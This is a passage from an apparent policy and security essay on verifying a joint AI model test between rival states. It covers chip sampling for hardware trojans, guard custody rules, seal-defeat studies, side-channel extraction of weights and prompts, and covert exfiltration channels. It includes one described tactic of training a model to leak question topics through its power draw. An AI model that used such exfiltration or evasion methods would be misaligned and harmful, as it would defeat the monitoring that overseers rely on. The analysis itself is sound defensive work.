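Suppose 5 of the 100 chips delivered for an evaluation have been altered, and state B picks 20 at random to dismantle. B has about a 68 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection when it samples the most sensitive nuclear material. To match that, B would have to dismantle 37 to 45 of the 100 chips.

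The calculation assumes that B always recognizes an altered chip after taking it apart. If B recognized only half of them, dismantling 20 chips would expose the cheating about 41 percent of the time. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post about enclave chips, suggests including some deliberately altered chips in the batch, with a sealed record of which they are. A and B could use these to test the inspectors. The post also warns that an inspector could invent a flaw. The states would want to keep the remains of each chip so that another laboratory could examine them.

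Random selection suits a radiation detector better than a rack of accelerators. An inspector needs only one detector, so if one in 100 is rigged, the chance of using it is 1 percent. A rack may need 72 accelerators, and a single rigged one might leak B's questions. If one accelerator in a batch were rigged, and B wanted a 95 percent chance of dismantling it, the two states would have to buy 1,440 and destroy 1,368. Governments could afford that, but they don't have the laboratories to examine so many.

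The method fails if someone has altered every unit in the same way. B could dismantle 99 of the 100 and find them identical. To detect the change, B would need a trustworthy design to compare them with, but a designer who planted the flaw would also control that design.

Altering every unit of a commercial chip would be risky for an attacker, because other customers, rival companies and foreign intelligence services could all examine their own units, and exposure could ruin the manufacturer. Altering only the shipment for the test site would be much less risky. Random selection and a concealed destination help against this targeted attack.

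### Processors from the 1970s

Another proposal is to use electronics so old and simple that inspectors can understand them completely. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built an information barrier for warhead inspections using the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 dates from 1975 and has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Its makers also had no reason to plant a flaw for use in a warhead inspection decades later.

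A 6502 is too slow to run A's model. It can do perhaps 10,000 small multiplications per second, so a model that used all of its trillion weights for each token would take about three years to produce one. But it could compare a finished score with a threshold and turn on a light. A and B could put such a device at the exit to limit the verdict to one bit. The device could not verify that the accelerators had computed the score correctly. To be sure of that, the states would need trustworthy accelerators or one of the designs that require no jointly trusted processor.

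The argument about age also applies, more weakly, to newer chips. An accelerator that left the factory before A and B began negotiating can't contain a flaw made for their test, though it could contain one intended for customers in general.

### An American chip in front of Chinese guards

American companies design the leading accelerators, so China would have reason to suspect a hidden flaw in them, whether it owned the model being tested or supplied the test questions.

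On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any. But American policy discussions do include such controls. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building many security blocks into future accelerators, so that a chip works only with a valid license. The proposal is meant to prevent dangerous misuse, but a Chinese official could read it as a plan for remote control.

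In January 2026 Washington began considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first. From Beijing's point of view, the chips would then make an extra stop on a rival's territory before delivery. The Commerce Department then tightened the rules again in November.

A shared site might need an exemption for shipping the accelerators to a building that China partly controlled, as well as one for Chinese staff to use them. Getting approval for the inspection could be harder than getting either exemption. American rules can treat even a visual inspection as an export if it reveals controlled technology to a foreign national. Chinese engineers who dismantled 20 of the newest accelerators to look for backdoors would also be learning how to build the chip. The United States could license the work,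 but the license would have to permit the technology transfer that the controls exist to prevent.

A and B could avoid part of this problem by choosing an older chip, such as the H20. Chinese companies already own many H20s, and Chinese laboratories can dismantle them without further permission from Washington. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. If the states used only 16 chips, they would need a batch of 320 instead of 1,440 for the same 95 percent chance of dismantling a single altered chip.

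Chinese inspectors could also compare chips from that batch with H20s bought years earlier for other purposes. If the chips matched, China could be fairly confident that nobody had prepared the shipment specially. To look for a flaw common to every H20, China would still want Nvidia's design files, which both the company and the US government would have to agree to release.

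## Whether two sets of guards and seals keep hands off the machines

If the hardware arrives unaltered, A's and B's guards must then keep anyone from touching it unobserved until the secrets are gone. They can't look away for long, because the memory attacks of 2025 can take only minutes. Nuclear forces and the managers of the internet's address system have used rules for this kind of guarding for years, and both have had failures.

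### Who may form a pair

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out a two-person rule for no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or a critical part of one. Each of the two people must have passed a reliability screening, completed the training and been assigned to that task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" and must stop it immediately. The guard at the entrance can't count as the partner of someone inside.

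The rule is broken if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if they did no harm. A member of a larger team may go briefly out of sight, for example into a lavatory, if nothing in there could affect the weapon.

The rule also applies to locks. During some maintenance at missile launch centers, two combination locks secure a door, and no one may know both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team also closes the door with a numbered wire seal and reads the number to someone off the site, both when attaching the seal and when breaking it. The team gets new seals every day and may not store spares on the site, where an intruder could find them.

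The Air Force accepts seals in place of people for some components, but not for a device that has handled a code nobody can overwrite. A's weights are a similar secret, since A can't change them after a theft. By that standard, the rack would need guards for as long as it held the weights, however good its seals were.

### When the partner is the likely attacker

An Air Force pair works for one government, and the two-person rule protects that government from an individual acting alone. Foreigners may join a pair at some allied bases, but only if their own government runs an equivalent screening program. A and B could hardly rely on each other's screening, since each would know only that the rival's guards were loyal to the rival.

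That makes collusion less likely, but A has easier options than bribing B's guard. It could distract him by setting off a fire alarm or having someone collapse in the corridor. A technician could claim to be replacing a faulty fan. Or A could count on the guard not understanding what he sees, because fitting an interposer looks much like pushing a loose memory module back into its slot.

The Air Force allows exceptions when an emergency threatens people or the weapon. A and B would need a stricter rule that counted any time one state was alone with the rack as a breach, whatever the reason. If the guards had to leave the building, the machines would shut down first. With two guards from each state on every shift, one could help a sick colleague without leaving either state alone with the rack.

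A guard who sees something wrong needs a way to stop it without a fight. The simplest way is probably to give each state a button that cuts the power and erases the keys. Either state could press its button to escape a bad score, so the agreement should specify that a stopped test has no result and limit the number of stops.

Guards would need practical training for this job. An interposer for plug-in memory sits between the module and its slot, so the module stands slightly higher than its neighbors. A careful attacker might hide the circuit inside a module that looks normal. A guard who had only heard a briefing might notice the raised module but would probably miss the altered one. Guards would need to take apart and rebuild the same model of server they guard, handle real interposers, and practice watching someone who fits one while chatting to distract them. They would also need photographs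 and serial numbers of every part.

A and B could make the guards' job much easier by forbidding anyone to open a case after a final joint inspection. An ordinary server crashes if someone removes its memory while it is running, so an attacker would prefer to fit the interposer before the secrets arrive or during a repair. Under this rule, engineers would do the inspection, and the guards would then only have to recognize an open case. If a machine failed, the states would end the test and start again. A rack should fail only about once a month, so a one-day test would seldom have to stop.

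### The ceremony for the internet's root key

A public example of divided access is the protection of the root cryptographic key for the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the system's records, and those signatures trace back to this single key. Anyone who copied it could forge records at the top of the system.

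ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and use the root zone key signing key (KSK), according to its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), from ICANN's IANA unit, describes the roles.

| Role | What the person controls | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
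| Ceremony administrator | Entry to the safe room, jointly with the witness; a guard key to the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry, jointly with the administrator; confirms that everyone followed the procedure | 1 |
| Safe security controller | The combination of one of two safes | 2, one for each safe |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which holds a smart card | 3 of 7 |

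The officers come from outside ICANN and from separate organizations. Every three months, enough of them travel to one of two sites for a ceremony that goes roughly like this:

1. The administrator and the witness enter the safe room together and escort the others in.
2. One controller opens the safe that holds the security module, a small armored computer containing the key. The other controller opens the safe with the deposit boxes.
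3. Three officers open their boxes. Each box needs both the officer's key and the administrator's.
4. The officers' smart cards go into the module one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the PIN for all the cards as 11223344, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and not from the PIN.
5. The module signs the keys for the next quarter. The officers have to stay until it is switched off.

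Cameras record the ceremony, and outsiders can watch it live. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) has the broadcast of the April 30 ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, whose agenda included destroying two old modules. Couriers carry copies of the key between sites in sealed bags. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and does not put it into use.

ICANN designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a full set of dishonest people is below one in a million, if 5 percent of them are dishonest. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Assume that two people are available for each of the four staff positions. The chance that at least one of two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The chance that three or more of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 percent. Multiplying gives:

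0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034, or about one in three million

The multiplication works only if each person decides independently whether to cheat. A's guards would not decide independently, because one order from A could make them all cheat. Adding more of them would therefore not make B any safer, since B can rely only on its own guards.

State A might still recruit some of State B's guards. If B had 20 guards and each had a 5 percent chance of being open to a bribe, the chance that at least one was would be 64 percent. If one guard from B worked each shift, A would only have to wait for its recruit's turn. If B instead drew two guards at random just before each shift, a given pair of recruits would serve together on average once in 190 shifts.

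### A jammed safe and an empty room

The ceremony's known failures have been problems with keeping it running. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff discovered a faulty safe mechanism on February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California. The lock had jammed just as they were about to replace it. In APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an officer recalls that a locksmith expected to need a few hours but took two days. Three officers were able to stay, and the ceremony went ahead on February 15.

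Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Four of them sent in their deposit-box keys and staff took their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN staff then held everything needed to use the signing key. The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony would cover nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could be held. The current fallback plan still lets officers send their deposit-box keys ahead, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025).

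That is a sensible choice for the internet, which has to keep working, but the test of A's model can be delayed by a month. A and B could therefore forbid anyone from standing in for either state's guards. If B's guards couldn't come, the rack would stay locked, with no secrets on it.

The ceremony is also an easier case than the rack. The module is small and spends most of its time in a safe, and both sites are in the United States, under an operator the officers have no particular reason to fear. People from different organizations have shared access for years, but this is little evidence of how the arrangement would hold up if one participant were a hostile government.

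### Six warheads that nobody checked

In August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone involved realizing it. The crew was supposed to move twelve unarmed cruise missiles on two racks of six, called pylons. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot had changed which pylons would go, but their daily working documents still listed one from the earlier selection, whose missiles still had their warheads.

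Four groups should have caught the mistake: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. Each was supposed to check what the missiles contained before accepting them. The first check takes about 45 minutes and should be finished before anything else happens, but crews routinely hitched up the trailer while it was under way. A sheet of paper had replaced the signs and orange cones that once marked unarmed missiles. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover with serial numbers for bomber weapons. Some crews interviewed by the Defense Science Board did not think that "verify" required them to go and look.

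The flight crew had the last chance to find the warheads before takeoff, but the navigator checked only one missile, on the pylon that was unarmed, according to *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* by Raaberg, the general who investigated for the Air Force. Raaberg also wrote that those in charge of scheduling "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received". After the flight, the bomber stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there noticed the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

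The broken rule required a physical check at each handover. A tow team has two members, but two people who share a wrong belief are no more likely than one to catch the error. The four checks also failed for much the same reason, so they did not give four separate chances of catching it. The calculation by Harack and colleagues on combining safeguards holds only for safeguards that fail independently.

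Rivals should be slower to take each other's word, which is an advantage of joint custody. But the shortcuts at Minot developed over years, and inspections missed them. Guards from A and B who share a room for months will find shortcuts too. At each change of shift, both teams could read out the serial and seal numbers and sign for them, and each state could compare the numbers with its own list, kept elsewhere. After Minot, the Air Force put a single munitions officer in charge of custody, according to the Associated Press. A and B would each need to appoint an officer to share that role.

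### How long a seal lasts

Guards can't watch every side of every machine all the time, so A and B would also seal the cases. The best-known tests of seals come from a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open and reclose it, or replace it with a copy, without being caught by the usual inspection. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reports an early round of these tests, and *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports a larger one.

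| | Johnston and Garcia | Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| Seals tested | 94 | 244 |
| Seals defeated | 94 | 244 |
| Successful attacks | 132 | 393 |
| Time to defeat | Average of 4.3 minutes over all attacks; from 3 seconds to just over 2 hours | Average of 1.4 minutes for the fastest attack on each seal; median of 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | Average of $56; at most $750 | Average of $78 for the fastest attack; median of $5 |

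Some of the seals were in use for nuclear purposes. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed. For half of the seals, the team thought of its fastest attack within 12 minutes, although it often needed much longer to become good at it.

These figures make seals look slightly worse than they are. The times are for a practiced attacker. The team proved only 7 percent of the 393 attacks in strict blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors, and it relied on its own judgment for 34 percent. Johnston also thought 60 percent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, usually a better way of attaching or inspecting the seal. A slide from the team, reproduced in Security Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Seals*, describes defeating seals as mostly a matter of fooling people. An inspector who has handled attacked seals and knows what to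 look for would do much better than one who checks only that the seal is there.

A and B could train such inspectors partly together. In September 2006, a joint US-Russian working group met in Moscow to discuss tamper-indicating devices and heard a talk on how to find their weaknesses (Johnston 2006, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Each state would still attach its own seal to every case. A could always replace its own seal, so B would rely on the one B attached.

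Ordinary seals are flawed because they must preserve the evidence of a break-in until someone inspects them, which gives the intruder time to remove it. The Los Alamos team instead proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a piece of information when they are attached and erase it when they detect tampering. An intruder then has no evidence to remove and would have to recreate the erased information to avoid detection. The team had built nearly two dozen prototypes by 2006.

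### Enclosures that react

A seal can only reveal a theft, whereas a tamper-responding enclosure is designed to prevent one by destroying the secret. In a typical design, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical resistance, which triggers a battery-powered circuit to erase the encryption keys. IANA requires the modules that hold root keys to meet one of two high security levels in American government standards. Modules at the stricter level must detect an attempt to get through the casing from any direction and erase their keys at once.

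An enclosure with a mesh that detects tampering and triggers erasure of the keys works well for a module that fits in a safe. A rack of accelerators needs thick power cables and coolant pipes, and each one makes a hole in the mesh. Erasing the keys would not be enough either, because the weights sit unencrypted in the accelerators' memory while the model runs. The enclosure would also have to cut the power, and even then memory chips can hold traces of data for a short time, especially if someone cools them.

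Radio and light can protect a larger space without wrapping it. A small transmitter fills a closed metal cabinet with radio waves, and a receiver records the pattern of echoes, which changes if someone opens a door or pushes in a probe. An optical system can detect a break in a glass fiber threaded through the doors, or any light in a dark case. Moving fans and warming metal also change the radio echoes, so a sensitive system will raise false alarms, and each one could wipe the machines in the middle of a test. A would also have to accept a radio transmitter in the same cabinet as its weights, which is what it fears B might hide there. An optical system needs no radio transmitter, but Johnston and Garcia defeated the two fiber-optic and three electronic seals in their sample.

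Nobody appears to have a finished tamper-proof enclosure for AI servers. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed these enclosures among the things engineers still had to design and manufacture. Until such enclosures exist, A and B would have to depend mainly on their guards.

### What an attacker could do in a few minutes

The table assumes trained guards from both states who never leave the rack. The times for swapping parts and hiding a device are rough guesses.

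| Attack | Time needed at the rack | What the guards achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an accelerator's package to probe its memory | Far longer than a few minutes, with laboratory equipment | They make it impractical |
| Fitting an interposer and extracting a key | 3 to 45 minutes | They make it impractical while the cases stay shut |
| Opening a sealed case and closing it again | Often under a minute | They prevent it if someone is watching that case |
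| Swapping a drive or memory module | A few minutes | They may miss it during a repair unless they check the part |
| Hiding a small recorder or transmitter in the room | Seconds | They may miss it without thorough searches at the door |
| Using a part planted before delivery | None | Nothing |

The times to worry about are therefore shift changes, alarms and U.S. Air Force-style emergency exceptions, along with maintenance visits.

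A and B still wouldn't know how often real guards would notice a real attempt to get at the machines. They could find out by building a mock site with a harmless model and hiring a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The guards should know that attacks will come but not when, and most shifts should pass without one so that the guards have time to get bored. The red team should attack at night, during staged emergencies and during repairs that seem routine.

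The most important number is the share of attempts that the guards stop before the attacker gets a key or a copy of the data. When the red team plays A, only stops by B's guards should count, because A's guards would keep quiet in a real attack. The trial would need many attempts. If B's guards stopped 59 out of 59, B could be 95 percent confident that its guards would miss fewer than one in 20 attacks of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to stop 299 in a row.

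The states should also measure the longest time either side was alone with the rack, how quickly the stop button cleared the machines, and how often a guard pressed it without good reason. In a separate blind test, they could mix attacked seals with intact ones and record how many of each the inspectors misjudged. If B's guards did well in the first week and badly in the tenth, B would know to replace them sooner.

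## What leaks through electromagnetic, power and acoustic signals

The rack's power cable could carry information about B's questions out of the room even while guards from both states watched every case. Spies have exploited electromagnetic emanations since the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024). Wim van Eck later published the first paper on exploiting them with equipment that anyone could buy.

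### How a computation shows in the current

Changing a bit inside a chip moves a small electric charge. A register that goes from 0101 to 1000 changes three bits and draws slightly more current than one that goes from 0101 to 0111, which changes one. The current creates a magnetic field around the wire, and rapid changes in the current send out radio waves. A nearby sensor therefore picks up a faint record of how many bits changed at each moment.

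An attacker turns this record into weights by guessing. A model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Suppose the total stands at 5, and the attacker knows the inputs but not whether the weight is 1 or 3:

| Input | New total if the weight is 1 | Bits changed | New total if the weight is 3 | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

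The weight is 1 if the signal is stronger for an input of 3 than for an input of 2, and 3 if the two signals are equal. A real weight may have tens of thousands of possible values. The attacker predicts the signal for each value over many inputs and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measured signals.

A single measurement is too noisy to show the signal because thousands of other circuits switch at the same moment. Averaging many runs reduces this noise and preserves the signal. Averaging 100 runs makes the noise 10 times smaller, and averaging a million makes it 1,000 times smaller. If the signal in one run is a thousandth the size of the noise, the two are equal after a million runs, and the signal is 10 times larger than the noise after 100 million.

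Each rival already has part of what it needs to interpret the signals. B wrote the questions, so it knows many of the inputs. If the model answers 1,000 questions one at a time, with 1,000 tokens per answer, it uses its weights about a million times. A is better placed because it has the model and can buy the same accelerators. It can record the signals from thousands of practice questions at home and compare them with whatever it picks up at the site.

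### What laboratories have recovered from AI hardware

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract weights from a graphics processor this way. They removed the heat sinks from two small Nvidia boards, of a kind used in cameras and drones, and placed a probe between parts of the power circuit. Recording took ten days for one board and one day for the other. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer measurements because they modeled the combined current of the 32 calculations that such a chip runs in step.

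The Kraken team also pointed an antenna at a desktop graphics card from a meter away, through glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a sum and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. In three attempts, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They write that exploiting this leak at a distance is not yet practical.

Some attacks recover a model's structure but not its weights. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) identified the layers of networks on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, with 99.91 percent accuracy when the chip's fan and heat sink were removed. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) told layers apart with a $3 magnetic sensor beside a graphics card's power cable, because the signal dropped sharply between steps of the computation. The signal depended on the kind of operation and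 not on the numbers being processed, so the sensor would not have revealed any weights. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU to recover a network's inputs rather than its structure.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to stealing B's questions, described in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*. They ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and recorded the moment when the model chose its next word. Among 50 medical and private words, they identified the right one 97.2 percent of the time. For words they had not practiced on, their top 100 guesses, out of 128,000 possibilities, included the right one 67 percent of the time. They could also reconstruct the gist of the user's prompt. They made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the model answer in a set form.

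Two studies measured the power draw of data center accelerators with the chips' built-in sensors instead of a probe. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified a model's family about nine times in ten. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover private content. The researchers gave a model comments by invented people, sent it harmless follow-up requests, and estimated each person's age from the accelerator's power draw.

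| Experiment | Device | Sensor | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano; Jetson Orin Nano | Probe on the board | Up to 20 million; up to 3 million | 9,564 parameters; 316 parameters |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe on the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B | Antenna 1 meter away | 2 million | Short lists of candidates for three weights |
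| Maia and colleagues | Several desktop graphics cards | Millimeters from the power cable | One batch of inputs | Layers and their sizes |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B | Probe under the board | 120,750, mostly for training | Output words; gist of prompts |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Nvidia A40 | Built in, 7 readings per second | 2 minutes per recording | Model family and size |
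| Fu and colleagues | Nvidia A100 | Built in, 50 readings per second | About 5 minutes per person | Age, with an average error of 7.8 years, against 11.3 for a fixed guess |

### From one board to a full rack

No published experiment appears to have used emanations to recover weights from a data center accelerator or text from a full rack. Intelligence agencies may have tried, but they would have little reason to publish.

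The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor, the block that does a graphics chip's arithmetic, while Nvidia's H100 has 132, and a rack may hold 72 accelerators. BarraCUDA suggests that a large chip might need several probes at once. An attacker would have to open a case and remove the cooling to place them, which guards should notice. From farther away, an antenna picks up all the chips together. If 72 accelerators made equal and independent noise, an attacker targeting one would need about 72 times as many measurements as for one running alone.

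The large number of weights also protects A. BarraCUDA needed about six minutes of computing per weight after the recordings were made. A trillion weights would therefore take one graphics card 11 million years, and 100,000 cards more than a century. The protection is weaker if A built its model by adding a small set of trained weights to a public one, because a thief needs only the additions. Recovering ten million added weights would take 1,000 cards about six weeks of computing, if the measurements worked on a rack at all.

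A might still learn something useful about B's questions from a crude signal. The model that Fu and colleagues used on the A100 consists of many specialized parts, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Different private histories led it to choose different experts, which changed how long the work took, and the total power draw showed when the work ended. The resulting estimates of someone's age were poor, with an error of 7.8 years, and each took repeated requests. But the total power draw of a data center chip did carry information about the content. A might learn the subject of a question this way long before it could read the wording.

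### Sound and shared wiring

Electronic components vibrate slightly as the current through them changes, which makes a faint noise. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, used this noise to recover full 4,096-bit decryption keys from laptops within an hour. They recorded it with a phone beside the laptop or a better microphone 4 meters away, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2013), *Acoustic Cryptanalysis*. An ordinary microphone picks up signals below 20 kilohertz, so it can't follow the individual operations of a processor running at billions of cycles per second. The attack worked because the researchers chose the messages that the laptop decrypted, which let them make long stretches of the calculation sound different depending on the key.

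The same information appeared in the voltage of the laptop's metal case. Genkin and colleagues could read it by touching the case with a bare hand, or from the ground wire at the far end of a network cable. A rack's fans and pumps are much louder than a laptop, and careful encryption software can hide the pattern. Even so, A and B should ban phones from the room and check where every ground wire goes.

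Data can also leak through the building's wiring. A computer's power supply switches on and off many thousands of times a second, and some of the resulting electrical noise enters the mains. In *Your Noise, My Signal*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2020) sent data from a desktop computer to a receiver elsewhere on the same power network, without a meter on the computer's own cable. Their slides report a top speed of about 30 bits per second and show that one receiver could receive data from four computers at once. If the test rack shared a supply with offices next door, someone there could try to pick up data from the rack through a wall socket.

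### When something inside transmits on purpose

The program that Shao and colleagues ran already had the data it was sending. It varied the computer's workload to encode that data in the power supply's noise. This is a covert channel, whereas a passive leak is an unintended side effect of ordinary computing.

Many ordinary computer parts can serve as transmitters. *PIXHELL* (2025) cites work that used the fans on graphics cards. The Register described a program that turned a power supply into a loudspeaker by starting and stopping the processor's work. It considered the attack too impractical for most people to worry about, partly because the receiver has to be nearby, but at a shared site the rival's guards are nearby. The method can also work on larger machines. A program on one server in a company's rack has sent at least 1 bit per second through the power line.

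A deliberate sender is harder to stop at an air-gapped site than a passive leak. Extracting a secret from a passive leak can take millions of measurements, but a deliberate sender can pick the most valuable 256 bits, transmit them through whichever physical effect is strongest, and repeat them until they get through. At 30 bits per second, a 256-bit key would take under nine seconds. Inspectors can measure passive leakage before the test by running a harmless model, but a planted device can stay off until they leave. The Soviet bugs in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow could do this.

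A might not need to plant hardware. It could train its model to give long answers to questions about power grids and short answers to everything else. The number of tokens in an answer was visible in the Kraken recordings, so A could tell from the rack's power draw which questions were about power grids. The attestation would still be correct, because the model would be exactly the one A had promised to bring. To prevent this, the test program could make every answer take the same time by adding dummy work after the shorter ones.

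### Shields, distance and clean power

A good shielded room, with a tightly sealed door, filters on the power lines and metal honeycomb over the air vents, can weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A public specification that the NSA issued in 1994 requires the same reduction for radio waves up to 10 gigahertz, but only 20 decibels (to one hundredth of the power) for magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz. The magnetic fields from slow changes in a rack's current therefore pass through the walls more easily than its radio signals.

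Distance also makes the attack harder, because a radio signal in the open loses 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold. The table starts from Kraken's 2 million measurements at 1 meter and assumes an attacker can record 1,000 runs per second. It also assumes most of the noise comes from the attacker's receiver, so every 10 decibels of loss requires ten times as many measurements.

| Position of the antenna | Extra loss | Measurements needed | Recording time |
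|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter, no shield | None | 2 million | 33 minutes |
| 100 meters, no shield | 40 decibels | 20 billion | About 8 months |
| 100 meters, shield with a badly fitted door (40 decibels) | 80 decibels | 200 trillion | About 6,300 years |
| 100 meters, good shield (100 decibels) | 140 decibels | 200 billion billion | About 6 billion years |

Open ground is not enough, since a dish antenna a few meters across might reduce the eight months to about a day. If most of the noise comes from the rack, it also fades with distance along with the signal, so the attacker is no worse off until the receiver's own noise exceeds it. But a good shield leaves such a wide margin that passive radio leaks to listeners outside it should be a minor worry. The Kraken team also expects metal shielding to solve the problem at a distance.

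The margin is much smaller against a planted transmitter. Suppose someone hides a 1-watt radio in the rack, using the same frequency as Wi-Fi. Its signal would lose about 100 decibels passing through the shield and 80 more on the way to a simple antenna 100 meters away, which would receive a billionth of a billionth of a watt. With only unavoidable thermal noise, up to about 360 bits per second could in theory get through. A practical receiver might get a tenth of that, enough to capture a key in about seven seconds. A and B would therefore need to search for transmitters from inside the shield, where a radio that strong would be very easy to detect while it was sending.

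Governments have standards for this, called TEMPEST. NATO's version has three levels, for an eavesdropper who could get within about 1, 20 or 100 meters, and the United States has a similar set. The distances are public, but the leakage each level permits is secret, so the United States could not easily show China which limits a rack met. China would presumably want to apply its own.

These standards also assume that the people closest to the equipment are on the owner's side. At a joint site, the rival's guards stand inside the shielding, a meter from the rack, so preventing them from carrying electronics matters more than adding another 20 decibels of shielding to the walls.

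Power lines need filters where they enter the room. These filters remove fast noise but have to let slow changes through, because the rack draws more power when it works harder. A battery inside the shield would avoid this leak. A rack of 72 accelerators draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so a one-day test would use about 2.9 megawatt-hours, which a battery the size of a shipping container can hold. The states could charge the battery, disconnect it from the grid and then bring in the secrets. Coolant would still carry heat out of the room, and its temperature would slowly follow the load.

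Keeping the load constant with dummy work hides the length of answers and the choice of experts, but not the numbers being processed. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues programmed a simple chip to do every calculation in the same order and time, whatever the data. They still used its power traces to pick the right one of four private facts for 51 out of 64 people. The chip was slow and repeated each calculation many times, so a rack would be a harder target. Shuffling the order of the multiplications, or mixing random numbers into them, would protect the values better but slow the test.

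### Monitoring instruments can eavesdrop too

Several of the sensors proposed for detecting tampering are instruments that attackers also use. For example, an acoustic detector is a microphone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters to check how much computing a data center does, but warns that such sensors need extensive vetting and constraints. When Chaudhuri and colleagues told Nvidia what they could learn from its power readings, the company said customers should turn them off for confidential computing. But the site operator needs at least some temperature readings to run the cooling.

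Taking readings less often helps against passive leaks, because one reading a minute would blur the differences that Fu and colleagues relied on. But a planted program could still send a message through the readings by changing the load or the temperature. One 8-bit reading a minute adds up to 11,520 bits a day, enough for 45 256-bit encryption keys. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to the agreement's rules, because their gateway can't detect whether a program has deliberately changed the temperature.

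It would be safer to keep the readings inside the shield and let only an alarm out. An old processor such as the 6502 could raise the alarm when the temperature passed a fixed limit. The two states would still have to treat each alarm as output, since a program could trigger false alarms to send a coded message.

### What a measurement on a full rack would settle

A and B could learn a lot by rehearsing with a public model and public questions. They would install the rack in its shielded room and let a team from each state bring its own receivers. The teams would listen from the guards' posts, outside the shield, on the power and ground wires and along the coolant pipes.

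In the most useful test, the rack would run one of two questions and the team would have to decide which. A team that guesses will be right about 500 times in 1,000, and one that is right 560 times is almost certainly picking up a signal. The states should run the test with one run per answer, then with 100 and with 10,000. If the team needs 10,000 runs to beat chance, B can protect itself by asking each question once. If one run is enough, the room needs better shielding, or the program must be changed to mask its load.

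A would have a reason to attack badly on purpose, so that B would trust the room and bring its real questions. B should therefore also attack an identical rack at home, using its best equipment and an open-weight model similar to A's. A could do the same with its own model to find out how much of the model's weights B might recover. Each could keep its methods secret and report only whether it accepted the room and what it wanted changed.

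## What the site operator can do through power, cooling and maintenance

A shielded room still needs electricity, coolant and someone to replace broken parts. The site operator can stop the rack at any time by cutting off the power or cooling. Stealing a key or changing a score from the plant room is much harder, because the operator would have to cause a particular error in the right chip.

### How an error defeats a chip

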